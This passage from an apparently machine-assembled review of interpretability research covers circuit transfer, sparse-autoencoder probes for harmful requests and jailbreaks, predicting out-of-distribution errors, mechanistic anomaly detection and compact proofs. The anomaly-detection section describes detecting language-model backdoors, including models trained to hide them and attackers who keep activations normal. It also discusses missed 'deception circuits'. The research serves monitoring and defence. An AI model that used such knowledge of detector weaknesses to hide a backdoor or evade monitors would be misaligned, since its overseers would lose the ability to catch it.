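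The algorithm described in words ("compute the depth, then find the last opening bracket at that depth") overstates the network's accuracy even more, because it is correct at every depth, while the network gets about a quarter of the deeply nested cases wrong.

Someone who relies on a simplified copy that understates how well the network performs may reject a system that works, or spend time preventing failures that never happen. If the copy overstates performance, they may miss real failures, which is usually worse when the aim is safety. A fixed safety margin can't correct for both errors, because the direction of the error depends on the simplification. One-hot attention also passed the test on new patterns but failed on depth, so success under one kind of shift didn't guarantee success under another.

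The experiment by Friedman and colleagues shows that a common way of preparing a network for interpretation can remove detail that the network needs on harder inputs. We can't infer from it how far the IIA of a well-tested causal abstraction would fall, because these copies are not causal abstractions. Rank reduction doesn't identify what the remaining dimensions stand for, and Friedman and colleagues didn't use interchange interventions to test whether nesting depth is a causal variable. To measure the fall in IIA, you would swap depths between strings and compute IIA separately for shallow and deep nesting.

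### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger but still small networks to predict the next character of Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. Each network had four layers of four attention heads, with 64-dimensional keys and queries. They reduced the rank of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

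The simplified network consistently agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. It was largest for an attention head that seems to help copy repeated names. With 16 of that head's 64 dimensions left, the simplified network kept 75% of the original's predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

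Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps are larger where a task needs an exact algorithm, such as finding one particular earlier word, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer. This would explain why they found no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. In human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the network doesn't need to match brackets precisely.

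The suggestion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In another task, networks translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. There was no visible gap when a known verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. All of these experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues point out that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

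A simplified model that describes a network's mechanism poorly can still help predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets and found that they fell into groups that followed different rules on unfamiliar strings. A model's internal patterns on familiar strings indicated which rule it would follow, even when it didn't use those patterns to carry out the rule.

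### Does a circuit found with one prompt format hold on others?

In larger language models, researchers more often look for a circuit than simplify a single head. They usually search using prompts generated from a few templates, so the circuit they find could depend on those templates.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how many connections the circuits shared. One task was subject–verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" needs a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Pythia-160M also used different circuits for different templates, and both models did so on indirect object identification (IOI) and a number-comparison task.

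Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in an unlimited number of ways. In one example, they intervened on a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. Training sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, tends to give more compact circuits but didn't clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

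*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports that IOI circuits cluster by prompt format. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate texts, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, finds that the kind of rewording matters. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data. In one test, circuits from the original and reworded prompts shared 75% of their connections, compared with 65–70% for two halves of the same dataset. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well reduced the overlap to 39–56% in one setting, depending on circuit size, though the circuits still had many components in common.

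A network may have several sets of connections that can perform the same task, so a circuit may work on a new format even if it overlaps little with that format's own circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests transfer by running a circuit from one variant of a task on another variant and comparing it with that variant's own circuit. Across three models, transfer failed in both directions by more than the sampling noise for seven pairs of variants. Four of the seven involved IOI, and replacing the people's names with letters caused a failure in all three models. Arithmetic and sequence completion had no such pairs. The circuits that failed to transfer overlapped by 30–48%, so moderate overlap doesn't guarantee transfer.

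The most encouraging result comes from the same agreement task on which Wu and colleagues found separate circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a single circuit that controls agreement across several templates. Copying its activations from one template to another generally worked about as well as copying them within a template, although activations from the simplest template didn't transfer well to the others. The circuit also worked with 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs and after most changes to the sentences, but not when an adverb was added just before the verb.

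These findings may be compatible. Wu and colleagues compared the most important connections for individual prompts, while the agreement study tested whether one fixed circuit was enough to control the answer across many prompts. A large enough circuit can be enough even if different prompts rely on different parts of it.

### When the network itself fails on the new format

In the circuit comparisons above, the network could mostly do the task in every format. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied a shift that also makes the network fail. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. For each format, they took the 1% of units with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer as its circuit. Overlap is the number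 of units in both circuits divided by the number in either:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English circuit contains about a quarter of the units in the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit is clearly related to the digit circuit. But someone who studied addition only with digits would describe a mechanism that the models largely don't use for words.

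The same pattern held for individual problems. If a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, its answer was almost always wrong. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but it still often failed. De Varda and colleagues can therefore predict failure more confidently than success, without knowing the correct answers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) had already linked a model's overall ability to generalise to how consistent its circuits are across subtasks.

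However, the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, a much simpler signal, predicted correctness at least as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness on English problems, while use of the digit circuit explained 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Use of the circuit added some information that the uncertainty didn't contain. But de Varda and colleagues identified only which units the models use, not which algorithm the units carry out, so this also doesn't test a causal abstraction.

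### Sparse-autoencoder features and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If SAE features are the concepts the network uses, they should keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs, and a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

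In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea and found the opposite. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT. The training prompts included some jailbreaks. The shifted test set came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

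The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. Smith and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (random guessing gives 0.5). The linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the shifted set. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used around 20 features could, and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted set.

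A second comparison is closer to the bracket experiment. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which is a simplified version of what the network computes at that point. They measured how much AUROC this lost compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
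| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss in AUROC was about 27 times as large on the shifted prompts as on familiar ones. A check on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant. The loss on the shifted prompts is still modest in absolute terms, leaving an AUROC of about 0.95.

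The comparison also somewhat favours the linear probe, because Smith and colleagues used the SAE features to improve the probe's training data. The features had revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts (only the harmless ones contained questions, for example), which the team removed before training the probes. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly. These findings and other negative results led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. By December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider move away from complete reverse-engineering towards methods that the team can check on concrete tasks with current models.

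Results on other tasks are mostly similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B, and found no consistent advantage for the SAE-based ones. On eight datasets with shifted test prompts, ordinary logistic regression generally did better.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms", which identified English texts containing that phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 on the same scale as AUROC. When they translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the inputs people had used to choose it, but too broad. An alignment map that used this feature for a high-level variable "the text mentions a living room" would give the wrong value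 on French text that mentions one, even if it worked well in English.

Linear probes don't always generalise either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer in the text provided. On the kind of questions used to find them, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and linear probes 0.9. On other datasets, the probe and several features did well with solvable and unsolvable equations, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions and the probe on questions about celebrities. Heindrich and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder contained better features for some of these datasets, but the usual search on familiar data hadn't picked them.

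*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a possible reason why both methods can fail. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions for different concepts overlap. A label that depends linearly on the concepts may then have no linear boundary in the activations. This can go unnoticed until familiar concepts occur in a new combination, such as concepts 1 and 3 when the training data only paired 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. SAEs also failed to recover the concepts in this setting, but sparse coding succeeded. It solves for the few active concepts separately on each input instead of using a trained encoder. The near-perfect linear probe for harmful requests shows that the problem doesn't arise under every shift.

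*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features from image models gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than baselines that used the original embeddings. So the failures in language models don't show that sparse features generalise badly in principle.

Classification is an indirect test because, as with any probe, the network may not use what the classifier finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs could miss a similar share of a real network's features without anyone knowing.

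Whether a simplified model matches the network on unfamiliar inputs matters most when researchers draw conclusions from what they don't find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified model could claim that the original is safe. They couldn't on this evidence alone, because the simplification may have dropped the circuit, or the circuit may be active only on inputs that nobody tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes treating the simplified model as a causal abstraction of the original, with the simplified model's features as the high-level variables. Researchers could then use interventions to test whether the two have the same mechanisms, and train simplified models to do well on that test.

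## Can an abstraction predict when the network will fail on unfamiliar inputs?

If an abstraction describes how a network gets its answers right, the network is more likely to be wrong on inputs where that description fails, so the mismatch can serve as a warning. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed two methods based on this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Both start from a high-level model that earlier research had proposed for a task, with variables located by distributed alignment search. Both also need a verified set of familiar inputs that the network answers correctly.

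### Moving a variable into inputs the network gets right

Counterfactual simulation is an interchange intervention with the new input as the source. The experimenter records the activations that carry a high-level variable $V$ on the new input $x$, copies them into the network's runs on $k$ verified inputs, and counts how often the output is the one the high-level model predicts:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i; x) = H(b_i; v)\big]$$

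Here $b_i$ is a verified input, $N(b_i; x)$ is the network's output on $b_i$ after the replacement, and $H(b_i; v)$ is the high-level model's output with $V$ set to $v$, its value on $x$. The experimenter can infer $v$ from the network's answer to $x$, so they don't need to know the right answer to $x$. The score is the IIA for a single source input.

One task is to say whether a price falls within a range. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is true if the price is above the lower limit, and Q is true if it is below the upper limit. The model's output is "yes" if both are true. Suppose the verified prompts are in dollars and the new one is "Does the following item cost between £3.50 and £8.00? Item: £6.25." The network answers "yes", so P and Q should both be true.

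To check P, the experimenter takes a verified prompt with limits of $5.00 and $9.00 and an item priced at $2.00. P is false here and Q is true, so the network answers "no". Copying in P's activations from the pound prompt should change the answer to "yes". The same check works for Q with an item priced at $12.00. If the answer stays "no" on many verified prompts, the network probably didn't make the comparison in the usual way on the pound prompt, and its "yes" there is less trustworthy.

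Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't need the $k$ extra runs. The experimenter trains a linear classifier on the verified set to read the value of $V$ from the same activations, and uses its highest probability as the score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j\, p_j(x)$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that $V$ has its $j$-th possible value. If the classifier gives a 55% chance that P is true and 45% that it is false, the score is 0.55. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which an ordinary probe for correctness does.

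Both methods can miss a variable that the network computes clearly but wrongly. On (9, 9, 4), the flawed adding network encodes 17 at L instead of 18 and outputs 21. The experimenter infers from this output that S is 21 − 4 = 17. Copying L into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 20, which the high-level model predicts for S = 17, so the test gives a perfect score even though the network's answer to (9, 9, 4) is wrong. A value probe would also read a clear 17. Computing S from the input would expose the error, but someone who can do that already knows that the answer should be 22.

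### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Besides the price-range task, they used indirect object identification (IOI), naming the country a city is in, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the fifth task, a prompt tells the model to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and the model then has to avoid revealing which book a passage comes from.

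Each task had two shifts, such as typos or names in Chinese, which changed the prompt's background details but not the task. The researchers chose shifts that lowered the network's accuracy, such as a rewording of the IOI prompt that reduced it from 98% to 71%. They compared their methods with the network's confidence (the average log-probability of its output tokens) and with ordinary linear probes trained on right and wrong answers.

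The measure was again AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives seven of the shifts, with the best score for any method that has several versions:

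| Shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Countries, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
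| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Value probing beat confidence on two of the other three shifts, scoring 0.870 against 0.777 when the price prompts had typos and 0.805 against 0.650 when the IOI prompt was reworded. On the third, which renamed the answer options in the multiple-choice questions, confidence, probes and value probing all scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

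Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages only in the version that uses just the tokens containing the answer. The version that uses the first few tokens scored 0.626. On the reworded prompt, the first-few-tokens version did better, scoring 0.739 against 0.491 for the answer tokens. Someone choosing a version in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

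Results on familiar inputs were a poor guide to which method would work better on unfamiliar ones. On price prompts in dollars, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.856.

Confidence also became less useful as the network made more mistakes. In another experiment on the country task, the examples in the prompt all came from one country. With Vietnamese cities, the network was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

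These results are strong, but for two of the tasks, price ranges and IOI, the high-level model computes the right answer itself. A user who had that model could check the network's answers without examining its internals. The method would be more valuable on tasks where nobody has such a model.

### Predicting errors from an incomplete model

Counterfactual simulation scored about 0.23 higher than the better of confidence and ordinary probes on both IOI with Chinese names and price ranges in another currency, two tasks whose mechanisms researchers know well. It gained only 0.04 on the multiple-choice questions with a distracting option, and on familiar multiple-choice questions it did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

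Huang and colleagues think this happens because their high-level model for these questions is very incomplete. It has a variable for the position of the chosen option, but it doesn't represent how the network decides which option is right in subjects such as international law or abstract algebra. The network can encode its choice of option B clearly even when it is wrong about the law.

An incomplete model can still be useful. The mechanism for naming countries is also only partly known, yet when the prompt contained different examples, counterfactual simulation beat confidence by 0.19 AUROC and the best ordinary probe by 0.07. The five tasks differ in too many other ways to show how much of the variation in results comes from incompleteness. A more direct test would remove variables from a well-understood model, for example by checking P but not Q, and measure how much the AUROC falls.

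High fidelity doesn't ensure good predictions either. On familiar inputs, variables with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. If it always identifies the item's price correctly and makes its mistakes in the later comparison, then a variable for the price will pass every interchange intervention but won't help predict those mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore propose that when two candidate locations have a similar IIA, researchers choose the one that predicts errors better.

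### Later tests on code and mathematics

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The high-level model had one intermediate variable, the model's internal verdict, and left out how the model reaches it. The aim was to predict which verdicts were right. Campos and colleagues changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The AUROCs were:

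| Shift and model | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language, Qwen3-Coder | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| New language, gpt-oss | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.646 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, gpt-oss | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
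| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss | 0.544 | 0.476 | 0.556 | 0.605 |

The only clear gain was for Qwen3-Coder on new languages, where value probing beat the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by 0.042 ± 0.021, averaged over language pairs. This gain came from the particular activations the alignment search had found, as random sets of the same size scored 0.48–0.61, compared with 0.70–0.75 for the learned ones. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the alternatives, and no method transferred reliably between benchmarks. The causal methods had no advantage for either model in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

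Even the successful predictions mostly identified hard problems. The AUROC in the table pools programs written for many problems, so a method can get a high AUROC by giving low scores to every program for a difficult problem. Among programs for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of about 0.62 under language shift. Such a method can help decide which problems need extra testing, but it is much less useful for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

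Campos and colleagues also found that layers with high IIA don't always give useful predictions. In three of the later layers of gpt-oss, swapping the verdict variable worked in 91–95% of cases, but once the language changed, value probing there did no better than it did with random activations. Two earlier layers gave better predictions, although their IIA was only 54–64%. In Qwen3-Coder, layers with an IIA of 95% did predict errors, so IIA alone couldn't distinguish a useful variable from a useless one.

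Ordinary probes can have the opposite problem, because they may detect information about correctness that the network hardly uses. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), removing the activations that encoded correctness changed only 1.5% of predictions. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that features with no causal role are unreliable signals, although the paper acknowledges that the removal may have missed the parts that affect predictions.

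A competition may provide a harder test. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose giving entrants an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem. Entrants would have to predict whether the model will still solve the changed versions. The organisers' first trials, with an 8-billion-parameter model, included two methods that don't use a causal abstraction. An ordinary probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on confidence signals was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so it isn't clear which method is better.

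### Flagging inputs that the explanation doesn't fit

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag any input that the network processes unusually, whatever the task. Researchers learn an explanation of the network on trusted inputs, where they believe it works normally. They then test whether the explanation holds on each new input and investigate the input if it doesn't. The test must work on one input at a time, and interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and local consistency can all provide such a test.

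Suppose no trusted input to the flawed adding network starts with two nines. The simple adder explains the network on every trusted input. On (9, 9, 4), the adder predicts that L should encode 18, but L encodes 17, so the tester flags the input. The adder also gives the right answer in this toy case, but the hope for real networks is that an explanation can expose an unusual computation even when nobody knows the answer.

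An explanation with an extra clause for the double nine would also fit (9, 9, 4), so the tester would flag nothing. Erik warns that too strict a test could force the explanation to include the mechanism that the detector is supposed to catch, even if the anomaly never occurs in the trusted inputs. For example, a test that takes X from (9, 2, 3) and Y from (1, 9, 3) makes the network add nine and nine, and only an explanation that includes the flaw will pass. An explanation used for anomaly detection should therefore cover enough of the network's normal behaviour to avoid constant false alarms, but leave the anomaly unexplained.

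Most experiments have used simpler descriptions of normal behaviour than a causal abstraction, and the results have been mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to trusted inputs, which were easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. A typical detector measured how far the activations were from their average on the trusted inputs, relative to their usual spread.

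The detectors' average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, and the best detector for each kind was nearly perfect. The average on questions about city populations was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although the balance of true and false answers also differed greatly between the trusted and test questions. The average was close to chance for both models when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked on every task and model. Trying many detectors helped less than one might expect, because most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but needs to improve before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

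Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test a new input by making many small random changes to the network's weights and recording how each one affects the loss on that input and on trusted inputs. If the network handles the new input by the same mechanism as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests an anomaly. The method avoids using activations because attackers can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations normal.

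The main tests of this method used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network. In image models, the method scored an average of 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, and it also worked on models trained to hide their backdoors.

The evidence for other anomalies, such as adversarial examples and out-of-distribution images, is preliminary. Keenan and colleagues' theoretical explanation also depends on a feature of backdoors. An attacker wants the network to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor has to use weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs. An ordinary mistake may come from the same weights as the correct answers, so the correlation could stay high.

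### Why a good ranking is not a guarantee

AUROC measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out some wrong answers scoring higher than every right one. Suppose a network gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A method scores 95 of the wrong answers below every right answer and the other 5 above every right answer. Its AUROC is 0.95, but the five answers it ranks as most reliable are all wrong. Rejecting low-scoring answers won't remove those five unless the user rejects every answer.

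The balanced test sets also make a warning look more informative than it would be in practice. Suppose a method's cut-off is set so that it flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In a balanced set, where half the answers are wrong, 90% of the flagged answers are wrong. Among the 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, the method would flag 90 wrong answers and 990 right ones. Only about 8% of its warnings would be correct, and it would miss 10 errors.

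The ranking itself can also fail under a new shift. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts when the programming language changed. When the problems changed from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, its AUROC was 0.453, which is worse than guessing. Testing it only on new languages would not have revealed this failure.

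## Can a compact explanation be turned into a proof about the network?

Unlike a test score, a proof doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. For a stated set of inputs $D$, it could establish that

$$|N(x) - H(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output, $H(x)$ is the output of the high-level model and $\delta$ is the largest error the user will accept. The probabilities of the inputs in $D$ can then change in any way, and the statement stays true without any limit on the size of the shift. It covers nothing outside $D$.

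To prove that a compact explanation holds, you have to show that the computation it omits never changes the output by more than $\delta$, even on inputs that nobody has run. A test only requires you to report how often the omitted computation changed the output, without analyzing it. If calculating its effect for a proof would take too much compute, you have to assume the worst effect it could have.

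### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to turn compact explanations into proofs about transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and only 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

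For each network $M$, they wanted a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A program $C$ computes it from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that for any network of this kind

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

Almost all of the proof's length is the record of running the program $C$, so length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs. If $C$ always returns zero, the proof is very short but the bound is useless.

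The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no understanding of the network, but it takes around $2^{47}$ operations. Each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of cases by 64.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the maximum. The attention head gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention. On (5, 40, 12, 7), nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the network outputs 40. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output also have small effects.

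Their first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. A mixture of 5s and 12s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So to show that the network is right on (5, 40, 12, 7), it's enough to check sequences that contain 40, 7 and at most one other number, either 5 or 12. The number of cases is now on the order of $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. For each case, the program assumes the worst ordering and uses stored intermediate results instead of running the whole network. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

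Shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. If the largest number is well above the others, the smaller ones get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so the program can assume the worst case for all sufficiently small numbers at once. It also assumes the worst effect that any last number could have through the direct path, without checking whether that last number can occur together with the other worst cases.

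| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified further | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that each proof guarantees changes. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. It leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

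These bounds are averages over equally likely sequences. But the program certifies sequences case by case, so a user can check whether a particular sequence is certified. For certified sequences, the guarantee holds under any shift in the input distribution.

Gross and colleagues built 102 versions of the proof, and the bound depended on the algebra as well as on the explanation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $f + g$, where both terms depend on $y$. When $y = 1$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10, and when $y = 2$, $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0. The sum is always 10, but minimising each term separately gives a bound of 0. If you know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, you can move its average for each $y$ into the first term before minimising, and the bound becomes 10. This change raised the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. A proof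 may therefore give a poor bound even when the explanation behind it is good.

### The rank-1 approximation of attention

The attention scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Each row corresponds to a possible last number in the sequence, and each column to a number that can receive attention. According to the explanation, the score depends only on the column, so all the rows are the same and you need only 64 values to describe the table instead of 4,096. Such a table has rank 1, which means that every row is a multiple of a single row.

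Singular value decomposition writes any table $A$ as a sum of rank-1 tables:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

Here $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are lists of numbers scaled to length 1, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the sizes of the parts. In the trained networks, $\sigma_1$ was about 7,800 and $\sigma_2$ about 13. The entries of $u_1$ were almost constant and those of $v_1$ rose steadily, so the first part is the explanation in matrix form, and the other parts are the remainder.

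The remainder might lower the score of the largest number and raise that of a rival. Two entries in the same row of the remainder can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2$. With last number $i$, largest number $j$ and rival $k$, the proof can therefore only rely on a gap in attention scores of

$$\sigma_1 u_{1,i}\,(v_{1,j} - v_{1,k}) - \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2$$

A larger ratio of $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ leaves more of the gap intact, which allows the proof to certify more sequences.

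Even a remainder this small noticeably weakens what you can prove. After the transformer divides the scores by $\sqrt{32}$, the second term could reduce the gap by up to 3.25, while each step in size adds only about 1.24. With this bound, you could prove that a typical network attends more to 40 than to 37, but not more than to 38 or 39. Gross and colleagues guaranteed an average accuracy of only 28.4% when they used singular values to bound the remainder, and 67.5% with a tighter method.

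The ratio also varied between networks, which made it possible to compare proofs of the same length. In one group of proofs that used singular values, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. When the ratio was 500 higher, the share of the true accuracy that the proof could guarantee was about ten percentage points higher. The bound is therefore a rough measure of fidelity that doesn't depend on which interventions a researcher samples.

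### How small unexplained terms add up

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over its nearest rival, and the remainder consists of 100 terms that each add or subtract 0.1 from that lead. If the signs are independent and random, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is usually between −2 and 2. The chance that they wipe out the lead is about one in 3.5 million. But a proof has to allow for all 100 terms being negative, which would make their total −10. The guaranteed lead is then 5 − 10 = −5, which doesn't show that the network gives the right answer.

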